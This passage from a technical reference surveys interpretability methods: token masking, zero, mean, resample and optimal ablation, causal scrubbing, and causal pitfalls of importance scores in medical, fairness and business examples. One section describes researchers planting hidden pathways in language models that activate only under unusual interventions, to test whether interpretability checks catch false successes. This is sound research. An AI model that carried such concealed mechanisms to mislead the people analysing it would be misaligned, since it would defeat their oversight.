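They then compared five ways of removing words on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. With each method, they removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured the model's accuracy. The mask token and the attention mask, which stops the rest of the network from reading the removed word, both did well. Vectors of zeros were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Averaging over words filled in by a generative model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

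That last result is surprising, because filled-in sentences should look the most natural. With a perfect generative model and an optimal classifier, averaging the predictions over filled-in sentences would give the best possible prediction from the remaining words. The problem must therefore be in the classifier, the generative model or the approximations. When most of a sentence is missing, a fluent replacement can easily change the meaning. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how natural an input is, because an ordinary sentence with the wrong meaning lowers it too.

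Hase and colleagues added to the training data a copy of each example with most of its words removed. Accuracy on sentences with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on complete sentences fell by 0.7 points on average. The differences between methods of removing words almost disappeared.

The extra training also reversed a comparison between two established methods for picking out important words, Anchors and LIME. Hase and colleagues kept only the words that each method chose and measured how much confidence the model lost. On the sentence pairs, the ordinary model lost 11.9 points with Anchors and 20.0 with LIME, so Anchors looked better. The model with the extra training lost 31.0 points with Anchors and 27.1 with LIME. But an analyst can't apply this remedy to a model already in use, because the extra training produces a different model.

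Most current language models learn to predict the next word and are never trained with a mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still replaces words with one, turning "He is a green hand" into "He is a [MASK] hand", and claims that this adds no unnatural signal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disagrees, because next-word models have never learned to treat any token as missing information. Its own model is trained to predict masked tokens at every position, so it does learn that the mask token means "no information here". The second view is more convincing, because a model can learn what the token means only by being trained with it.

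*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides words with the attention mask instead of deleting them, because deleting a word shifts the positions of all the later ones. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on the deletion method, so analysts should compare only scores from the same method. In the prompt "The capital of France is", hiding "France" tests what the model answers without a country, whereas replacing it with "Italy" tests whether the answer changes with the country.

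### Four kinds of ablation

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks call removing a unit *ablation*. The unit may be a single neuron, a whole layer, or an *attention head*, which moves information between words. A unit's output on a given input is its *activation*. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero, and *mean ablation* sets it to its average. *Resample ablation* replaces it with the unit's activation on another input chosen at random, which is permutation importance applied to a unit's activations instead of an input feature. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) added a fourth kind, which sets the activation to the constant that damages the model's output least.

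A linear example shows how these differ. Suppose the output depends on the activation A with coefficient β, and the score is the mean squared change in the output. Replacing A with a constant c gives

β² × E[(A − c)²] = β² × (Var(A) + (E[A] − c)²)

The table compares two units with β = 1. The first has mean 0 and variance 1, and the second has mean 3 and variance 0.1.

| Ablation | Score | First unit | Second unit | Question |
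|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | β²(Var(A) + E[A]²) | 1 | 9.1 | What happens if the unit is switched off completely? |
| Mean | β²Var(A) | 1 | 0.1 | What happens if the unit always gives its average output? |
| Resample | 2β²Var(A) | 2 | 0.2 | What happens if the unit responds to the wrong input? |
| Optimal | β²Var(A) | 1 | 0.1 | How well can the rest of the model do if the unit carries no information about the input? |

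The second unit ranks first under zero ablation and last under the others. Its activation hardly changes with the input, but the output depends on its constant contribution. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) likewise notes that zero ablation removes both a head's average and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper uses zero ablation because its goal was to find out what happens when a group of heads is turned off.

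The formula also explains why the choice between zero and mean ablation matters only in some networks. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units most involved in judging grammar in seven language models. In five of them, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999, because the average activations were almost zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages are far from zero.

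The two methods also agreed in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Replacing the outputs of the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school maths problems with zeros lowered the model's score by 40.6 points, and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36.3. This agreement is worth checking for each model because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026).

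### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson argue for the optimal constant because a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes what the unit conveyed about the input, and it can insert false information, which they call *spoofing*. A random replacement can't have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average over the losses of different constants. Any loss beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing.

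They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". For the median attention head or layer, the score from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the score from zero ablation, 33.0% of the score from mean ablation and 17.7% of the score from resample ablation. Optimal and mean ablation give the same score in the linear example, so the large gap between them here shows how far the network is from linear, and that even an average activation can disrupt later layers.

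Optimal ablation lies between shuffling and refitting. Leave-one-out refitting lets the whole model adapt to the removal of a feature, whereas optimal ablation adjusts only one constant. The analysis is therefore still about the existing model, but Li and Janson concede that the constant might trigger a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks.

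### Removing a few units or keeping only a few

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers can test this by removing the circuit, or by keeping it and replacing everything else. The type of ablation usually matters much more in the second test, because most of the network is replaced.

In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points when they removed the components identified as the circuit, but disagreed strongly when they replaced everything else. Zero ablation made the circuit look best because most of what the model computes at a position lowers the score of the word it finally predicts, and zeroing removes that effect. Suppose the circuit adds 5 to a word's score and the rest of the network subtracts 3. Setting the rest to zero raises the score from 2 to 5, so the circuit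 seems to work better alone than the full model does. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also found that scores for kept heads varied more under zero ablation, and suggests that removing interfering heads may be one reason.

A circuit found with one type of ablation can fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found its circuits by replacing activations outside the circuit with values from an altered prompt. When it used averages instead, its circuits for one task scored 0.00 in two models, though one in a third model still scored 0.92. An accuracy figure for a circuit therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the type of ablation.

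The choice of replacement values also affects how circuits found by hand compare with those found by computer. Under mean, resample or counterfactual ablation (which takes activations from the same sentence with other names), Li and Janson's search found circuits for the sentences about Mary and John that were smaller than the manual circuit and had 84% to 85% lower loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Much of the manual circuit's apparent weakness came from the values that the researchers put into the rest of the network.

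Removing all the supposedly unimportant components together can hide a mistake. If two of them cancel out, like x₁ and x₂ in the model x₁ − x₂, removing both changes nothing, although removing one would. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore uses a stricter standard, which requires the output to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant components is removed. During training, it tests this by reducing each of these components to a random fraction of its strength.

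When units interact, a test's result can also depend on whether it changes a unit in the original run or in the altered one. Suppose the output is a × b, where units a and b are both 1 on the original input and 0 on an altered one. Setting a to 0 in the original run lowers the output from 1 to 0. Setting a to 1 in the altered run leaves the output at 0, because b is still 0. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the standard score for swapping activations includes such interaction effects. These effects grow with the distance between the old and new activations, and are negligible if the network is nearly linear between the two.

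### Causal scrubbing

Resample ablation takes a replacement from any other input. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) introduced *causal scrubbing*, which restricts the choice to inputs that share certain properties with the original.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* sequence examines a network that classifies strings of brackets. Suppose a researcher thinks that the only information one attention head passes to the later layers is whether a string has as many opening as closing brackets. For the string "(())", she replaces the head's activation with its activation on another string that has as many opening as closing brackets, such as "))((". She does the same for the other strings, always using a replacement string that matches the original in this property. If her hypothesis is right, the network should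 perform as well as before.

For a single head, this is relative importance with the property as the conditioning set G. If the loss rises, the head's activation still depends on the target or on the rest of the network, even given G. For example, the activation might also encode whether a closing bracket comes too early. Counterfactual ablation is similar, but its conditioning set is everything in the sentence except the names.

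The similarity is weaker in other respects. An analyst who uses relative importance usually learns most from a non-zero score, whereas the researcher here hopes for no change, which is weaker evidence because gains on some inputs can offset losses on others. She also has to test a hypothesis about many units at once. Causal scrubbing gives each unit an activation from its own matching input, or from a random input if she considers the unit irrelevant. This tests the hypothesis as a whole and doesn't produce a score for each unit.

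The two methods also differ when the conditioning set grows. For tabular data, conditioning on all the other features is often useful. Li and Janson point out that inside a network, the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's activation almost exactly. Redrawing the activation conditional on all the other neurons would return nearly the old value, so almost every neuron would score about zero.

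*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies language models in which most connections are zero, which makes their circuits easier to read. It tests those circuits with mean ablation, after finding in early trials that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy. A circuit can therefore pass a mean-ablation test even if the explanation of how it works is incomplete.

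### How far a network leaves its usual states

Nearly every intervention on a single unit creates a combination of activations that no real input produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping individual activations between inputs is guaranteed to keep the network in its usual states only if every combination of the activations' usual values can occur. For example, if the usual states of two units fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

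Putting a network in an unusual internal state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it is a problem if the network then produces the expected answer through a mechanism it never normally uses. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ always equals h₂ on real inputs, so only h₃ and h₄ normally affect the output. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first also gives −1, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that h₂ normally determines the answer. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

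In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often this problem occurs. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the network outside its usual states. Liu and Chen then made 1.4 million interventions, such as trying to change the next word from "he" to "she" after "The king from Paris said that". They switched the pathways off to check which successful interventions depended on them.

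Measuring how unusual an inserted activation was did not reliably identify false successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at separating false successes from genuine ones, where 0.5 is guessing. The false successes were often closer to the usual states. A better test forced later units back into their usual ranges and measured how much of the answer disappeared. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units had left their ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

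In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on later units outside their usual ranges. However, the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of unit values was unusual, so it could have missed many such cases. Liu and Chen tested swapped activations, average differences and learned directions, but not zero or mean ablation, so the 0.8% figure doesn't apply to ablation.

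Interventions found by optimisation are riskier. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of their successes went through the planted pathways when individual units left their ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen excluded the most obvious directions from the search, and 49 of its 154 successes on a grammar task depended on units outside their usual ranges. These results are indirect evidence against Li and Janson's view that an optimised constant is unlikely to trigger an unused mechanism.

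A penalty for unusual later states helped in GPT-2, where it cut the share of pronoun successes that relied on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) instead learns what usual states look like. It trains a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, on a language model's activations and uses it to keep altered states realistic. This model could serve as a sampler for internal units, but the researcher would still have to choose a small conditioning set, because conditioning on all the other units would leave almost no variation to sample.

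## Wrong conclusions when the measure does not fit the question

Researchers who overwrite a unit inside a neural network are changing a cause of the output. Most users of importance scores, however, have only a table of observations. Many want to know about causes outside the model, such as what makes people ill, and even an exact score can lead them to the wrong conclusion about those causes.

### A symptom that outranks every cause

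Suppose a clinic predicts how badly a patient's arteries are damaged (Y) from salt intake (X₁), blood pressure (X₂), cholesterol (X₃) and chest pain (S). In this invented example, all variables are on made-up scales and are related as follows:

X₂ = X₁ + noise, Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise, S = Y + noise

Salt and cholesterol are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each noise term also has variance 1.

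Under squared error, the optimal model is 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.5s. It averages two equally good estimates of the damage, which are the sum of blood pressure and cholesterol, and the pain. Salt has a coefficient of zero because it adds nothing once blood pressure is known. The formulas from the earlier sections give these exact scores:

| Measure | Salt (X₁) | Blood pressure (X₂) | Cholesterol (X₃) | Chest pain (S) |
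|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-in | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Effect on Y of raising the feature by one unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Chest pain has the highest score on all four measures, but it is the only feature with no effect on the arteries. If painkillers lower the pain by two points, the predicted damage falls by one point but the actual damage stays the same. Salt scores zero on three of the four measures, but cutting it by one unit would reduce the damage as much as lowering blood pressure or cholesterol by one unit.

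The model itself is fine. If a patient really eats less salt, blood pressure, damage and pain all fall by the same amount on average, and so does the prediction. The first three scores do not capture this effect because they replace or remove the salt column and leave the other columns as they were. They are correct answers to other questions. For example, they show that a clinic that can afford only one measurement should ask about chest pain.

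Removing the symptom from the model only partly helps. The optimal model is then x₂ + x₃, whose coefficients match the effects of blood pressure and cholesterol. But blood pressure varies twice as much as cholesterol, so their permutation scores are 4 and 2, and the ranking still differs from the ranking by effect. Salt still scores zero. To find its effect, the clinic has to leave out blood pressure as well, which gives the model x₁ + x₃.

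*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives the conditions for a causal reading of a related tool, the partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as the analyst varies one feature. The curve shows the feature's average causal effect if the model performs well and the remaining features are a valid adjustment set, meaning that they remove the non-causal associations without blocking the causal ones. In the full model of the example, the slopes of the four curves are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the true effects are 1, 1, 1 and 0. All four slopes are wrong, although no model predicts better. In the model without chest pain, two of the three slopes are right. A set of features that is valid for one effect can be invalid for another, so one model often can't give every effect correctly.

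### Causes missing from the table

A feature can also predict the target because both depend on an unrecorded variable. Suppose smoking stains the fingers and damages the lungs, and the data include the stains but not the smoking. Let the stain and the damage each equal the amount smoked plus independent noise, where the amount smoked and both noise terms have variance 1. The best prediction of the damage is then half the value of the stain. The stain scores 1 on permutation and conditional importance and 0.5 on both refitting measures, although removing it would not reduce the lung damage.

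Raskutti and colleagues simulated a version of this with six features, each a noisy reading of its own hidden cause. All six are associated with the target, both alone and given the others, and improve the predictions, but none has any effect on the target. Comparing the measures would not reveal the problem here, because they agree. In the chest pain example, their disagreement about salt could have alerted an analyst that something was wrong.

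A hidden cause can also conceal a real effect. Suppose doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients, but the data don't include severity. The dose equals severity plus noise, and later symptoms equal twice the severity, minus the dose, plus noise. Each unit of the drug therefore reduces symptoms by one unit. But if severity and both noise terms have variance 1, the covariance between dose and symptoms is 2 − 2 = 0. If everything is normally distributed, dose and symptoms are independent, and the dose scores zero on every measure in an optimal model trained on the dose alone. An exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation is a common danger wherever doctors choose treatments according to need.

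The developers of SHAP, a software library that computes Shapley values for predictions, warn users about interpreting its results causally. Their article *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* describes a customer retention model whose top three features are the discount offered, the advertising spend and the number of bugs the customer reported. The third-place ranking of bug reports does not show what would happen if the product had more or fewer bugs, because heavy users may well report more bugs and also be more likely to stay.

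### Features that only cancel noise

A model can rely on a feature that is not associated with the target. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a blood glucose test for diabetes where the patient was told to fast but ate breakfast. In its simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they ate that morning.

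By this formula, a patient with a reading of 125 has about an 81% probability of diabetes after eating 30 grams of carbohydrate, but only about 3% after eating 60 grams. The doctor should therefore ask about breakfast, and a good model will use the answer. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, because the food accounts for the high glucose. Someone who mistook this association for a causal effect would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

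Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*. It improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. The glucose reading is a collider, like those in the section on relative importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses a linear version, which shows how high a suppressor can score. Let x₁ be the target plus a distractor, let x₂ be the distractor alone, and let the distractor have nine times the variance of the target. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts perfectly. With a target variance of 1, the scores are:

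| Measure | x₁ (target plus distractor) | x₂ (distractor only) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 20 | 18 |
| Conditional | 2 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-in | 0.1 | 0 |

Three measures give x₂ 90% of the score of x₁, although x₂ is independent of the target. Only leave-one-in refitting gives x₂ a score of zero, but it also makes x₁ look almost useless.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list permutation importance, Shapley values and LIME among the methods that give suppressors non-zero importance. (LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it.) They argue that a score should be non-zero only for features associated with the target, because otherwise analysts can't rely on it to check models, make discoveries or choose what to change. Age is one of their examples of a likely suppressor. If a disease depends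 on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age, a model needs age to judge whether a reading is high.

The warning is justified, but a measure that meets the requirement answers only question 1, whether the feature is associated with the target on its own. A doctor deciding what to ask patients needs the answer to question 2, and for her a positive score for breakfast is correct. The mistake is to read that score as evidence that breakfast and diabetes are related. An analyst can guard against this by also computing a leave-one-in score. A feature with a leave-one-in score of zero and high conditional importance is either a suppressor or part of an interaction, like the XOR coins, but the two scores don't show which.

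Whether to remove a misleading feature also depends on whether it is a suppressor or reflects a confounder, a common cause of the target and another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that explanation methods do not distinguish the two. Haufe and colleagues cite an image classifier that relied on a watermark that happened to go with the right answer. Such a model can fail on images without the watermark, so its developers should remove that dependence. Breakfast is a suppressor in the diabetes model, so removing it would only make the model worse.

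### Setting the context instead of observing it

Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that avoids crediting suppressors. The ordinary Shapley value of breakfast averages what it adds alone, which is nothing, and what it adds when the glucose reading is known. In their version, the second term is calculated as if someone had *set* the patient's glucose to a given level. Breakfast then no longer explains the reading, so it adds nothing and its value is zero.

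In a second invented example, the patient fasts and the features are glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). A high BMI is associated with diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley values have the opposite sign because, at a given glucose level, a high BMI could explain the reading instead of diabetes. Causal Shapley values have the expected sign.

Ordinary and causal Shapley values also differed on real data, where the task was to predict the amount of one protein, PKA, from the other proteins in a known signalling network. Considered alone, a high level of the protein PKC goes with slightly more PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values show a mixed or even negative relation, while its causal Shapley values show a slight positive one. A biologist could therefore have reported opposite signs from the same measurements. The difference is small, though, and the correction depends on the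 published network being right.

This method doesn't measure a feature's causal effect, because it sets the context but only observes the feature. Chest pain would therefore keep a positive value in the artery example. Versions that also set the feature give symptoms a value of zero, so they don't help with diagnosis, where doctors rely on symptoms. All of these versions need a causal diagram, and Martin and Haufe's also needs two fitted models for each feature and each subset of the other features.

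### Five meanings of "irrelevant"

Raskutti and colleagues organise these problems around *null importance*, their term for what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. They distinguish five main meanings: the feature has no association with the target on its own; it has none given all the other features; leaving it out does not raise the lowest risk that a chosen type of model can reach; a given model's output does not depend on it; or changing it has no effect on the target.

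They also prove that some of these meanings coincide when the target is an exact, smooth function of the features and no feature is determined by the others. In that case, a feature is absent from the function exactly when it adds no information given the others. Analysts can seldom rely on this, because real targets are noisy and real features overlap.

Raskutti and colleagues separate the meanings of relevance by simulating datasets with 18 features, of which twelve are pure noise and six have a designed role. The next table shows how they classify the features that are relevant in only some senses. "Used in the formula" refers to the formula for the target's mean, which served as the model.

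| Features | Associated alone | Associated given the others | Needed for lowest risk | Used in the formula | Affects the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the true causes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Readings of hidden causes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier links in a causal chain | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Squared copies, with linear models only | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
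| Features that affect only the spread | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

No two rows are the same, so even a perfect estimate for one column can't replace an estimate for another.

In the dataset with near-copies, three features determine the target, and each has a highly correlated copy. The copies also correlate with the target, so a scientist who used that correlation to look for causes would have reported six instead of three. The lasso and knockoffs gave the copies almost no importance, and knockoffs separated the causes from the copies better as the sample grew. MinShap gave all six features zero importance, because each true cause adds little once its copy is known and the minimum of many noisy estimates tends to be too low.

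Each chain has three links, and only the last one enters the formula. Raskutti and colleagues write that SAGE did "worse than all other methods" here because it gave importance to the earlier links. That is right if the goal is to drop redundant measurements. But by their own classification, the earlier links do affect the target. On these data, a doctor looking for something to treat would do better with SAGE or plain correlation than with the methods that gave those links no importance.

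In the squared-copies example, the target depends on the squares of three features, and three other features are noisy copies of those squares. The lasso, a linear method, assigned the importance to the copies. For linear models, the ranking is completely reversed because the three true causes are useless to a model that can't square them. Permutation importance favoured the true causes, but Raskutti and colleagues had used the true formula as the model, which no analyst has in practice.

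The features in the last row can mislead someone looking for causes. Suppose a treatment makes half of the patients much better and the other half worse by the same amount. The average outcome doesn't change, so the treatment scores zero under squared error, and a hospital could wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

Raskutti and colleagues also examined mean decrease in impurity, a score that adds up how much a feature's splits improve the fit of the trees in a forest. They could not match it to any of the five meanings. If two features are exact copies, their shares of the score depend on the forest's random choices.

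### A false positive larger than a true one

The five-feature simulation by Ewald and colleagues, described in the section on refitting, shows that it is hard to fix a mismatch between measure and question by ignoring small scores. They trained both models on 7,000 rows, and each had an R² above 0.99 on test data.

Even so, the linear model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, although neither feature is related to the target. The difference between X₁ and X₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the training data put almost no constraint on its coefficient. A rough calculation gives a standard error of 1.2, so a coefficient of 0.36 could easily arise by chance. On real rows the term changes the prediction by less than a thousandth. When x₁ is shuffled, the two parts of the term no longer cancel, and this term alone gives x₁ a permutation score of 2 × 0.36² ≈ 0.26, about 25 times the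 model's whole error of 0.0103.

X₄, by contrast, does add a little information given all the other features. Its exact conditional score is 0.04, about 1% of the score of X₅, while the irrelevant x₁ gets about 6% of the highest permutation score. A cutoff at 5% of the highest score would therefore wrongly keep x₁ under permutation importance and wrongly drop X₄ under conditional importance.

Marginal SAGE gave x₁ and x₂ negative scores in the same linear model. Negative scores are easier to recognise as a warning than positive ones. Conditional SAGE correctly identified X₃, X₄ and X₅ as the features associated with the target given at least one subset of the other features.

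### Cancer genes under twelve methods

Real data rarely come with a known answer, but Raskutti and colleagues show how much a list of promising genes can depend on the method. They used 461 breast tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, 362 ductal and 99 lobular. The 300 features were measurements of gene activity, microRNAs (short molecules that regulate genes) and proteins. A random forest distinguished the two types fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

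They then applied twelve importance methods. MinShap gave zero to every feature, which fits the strong overlap in the data, where half of the features had a correlation of at least 0.72 with another feature. Someone who took the zeros at face value would conclude that none of the features help to tell the tumours apart.

Differences in how widely the other eleven methods spread the importance accounted for 80% of the variation between them. Correlation and the refitting methods spread it over many features, which Raskutti and colleagues take as a sign that most features carry some information. For the refitting methods, noise may be a better explanation. The team evaluated those scores on about 140 tumours and used absolute values, so chance differences in either direction count as importance. In one of their simulations, such noise hid the real signal completely.

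A further 14% of the variation seemed to separate methods that follow the model's output from methods that account for the other features. Two features illustrate the difference:

- Beta-catenin, a protein, scored high on integrated gradients, a method that adds up how steeply the prediction changes between a baseline and the actual input. The predicted probability changes sharply with this protein. But knockoffs did not detect any association with the tumour type given the other features.
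- The microRNA MIMAT0000267 scored high under both the lasso and knockoffs, although the forest's average prediction hardly changes with it.

A laboratory that can follow up only one molecule would choose a different one depending on the method. The methods disagree partly because they use different models: the refitting methods used boosted trees, the lasso is linear, and integrated gradients explained the forest. None of the twelve shows which molecule would change the tumour if altered. For a laboratory without a more specific question, E-cadherin, a protein with modest importance in both senses, may be the safer choice.

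### One fairness question for each meaning

The same confusion can affect judgements of whether a model discriminates. Raskutti and colleagues sort the common fairness criteria by the sense in which a protected attribute, such as race or sex, has to be irrelevant:

- *Demographic parity* requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute.
- *Equalized odds* requires this among people with the same true outcome. *Equality of opportunity* requires it only among those whose true outcome is positive.
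- *Proxy fairness* requires that no other feature reveals anything about the attribute that the remaining features don't.
- *Individual fairness* requires similar people to get similar predictions. Raskutti and colleagues translate this as a prediction that doesn't change when only the attribute changes.
- *Counterfactual fairness* requires that the prediction would stay the same if the attribute itself had been different, along with everything it influences.

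A hypothetical hiring test shows how these criteria can conflict with an importance score. Half of the applicants belong to a group that loses one point on the test because of badly written questions, whatever their ability. The target is ability, which is the same on average in both groups. One model predicts ability from the test result alone. The other also takes group membership as an input and adds the lost point back, so it predicts ability exactly.

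| | Test result only | Test result and group |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation score of group | 0 | 0.5 |
| Demographic parity | Violated | Met |
| Equalized odds | Violated | Met |
| Proxy fairness | Violated | Violated |
| Prediction unchanged when only the group entry changes | Met | Violated |
| Counterfactual fairness | Violated | Met |

An auditor who treats a high score on the protected attribute as a sign of bias would approve the model that underrates one group and reject the one that corrects the bias. Group membership is a suppressor here. Haufe and colleagues make the general point that a high score for a protected attribute may only mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from other features.

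The example also shows a weakness in the translation of individual fairness. The second model gives equally able applicants the same prediction, which is surely what individual fairness means informally, but it fails the formal version. Raskutti and colleagues classify equalized odds as a conditional criterion, but conditional importance doesn't test it, because equalized odds compares predictions among people with the same outcome, while conditional importance redraws the attribute among people with the same other features.

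The fairness criteria generally can't all hold at once. If the groups differ in the outcome, a perfect prediction meets equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Someone has to decide which criterion applies before an audit can begin, and that decision can't be based on importance scores. The methods for tracing indirect influence, described in the section on relative importance, are useful only after the criterion has been chosen.

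### How practitioners choose

There is little evidence on how people choose between methods, and it is not encouraging. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for a model that predicts whether a criminal defendant is at high risk of reoffending. When the two explanations disagreed, the participants said which one they would rely on and why. Their main reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33% of cases), a better match with their intuition (32%), and the view that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

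None of these reasons concerns the question that the explanation should answer. But the study asked participants which explanation they would rely on without telling them what question it should answer, so it could hardly have found many people who chose on that basis.

The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb for resolving disagreements or no way to resolve them. That is 12 of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work. The study is from 2022 and mostly compares explanations of single predictions, not the scores covered in this reference.

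In a larger review, *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, most of them in leading journals. In 42% of these papers, the researchers read the explanations as facts about the data rather than about the model. One paper drew conclusions about which smartphone features customers prefer, and another about what satisfies hotel guests and how managers should plan their services.

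Ragodos and colleagues then tested such readings on simulated data with known linear effects. The explanations often gave the wrong direction for an effect, even when the features were independent and the model was accurate. For SHAP, this happens because a feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If a feature raises the target by 2 per unit, a customer who is one unit below average gets a SHAP value of −2. That value is correct, but a reader who takes the minus sign as the direction of the effect will wrongly conclude that the feature lowers the target. Dividing the SHAP value by the difference from the average fixes this case, but Ragodos and colleagues conclude that such explanations should only suggest hypotheses, which other methods then have to test.

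*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, a medical paper, advises researchers to complement SHAP with methods such as LIME and permutation importance to "confirm robustness". But agreement between measures is weak confirmation. In the artery example, all four scores rank chest pain first, and all four would mislead someone choosing a treatment. Disagreement between scores, as with salt, doesn't show that any of them is unreliable.

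By contrast, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study that predicts live births after fertility treatment, correctly warns that the high importance of embryo quality or the woman's age is not evidence that changing them would change the chance of a birth. In some fields, the question of how to interpret importance hardly arises yet. The review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that only 16 of 169 studies that used AI to detect or predict kidney disease reported any method of explanation.

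Even with a suitable measure, the result can depend on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) kept the measure fixed and compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case. Across 93,510 comparisons on 20 datasets, the two models differed in at least one of their top three features by SHAP value 76.8% of the time, and had none of the three in common 8.0% of the time. The first figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because a swap between third and fourth place is enough to count. Still, a bank that explains a refusal by its model's top three features should not present them as the reasons why people default, because another model that refuses the same applicant may well have different top features.
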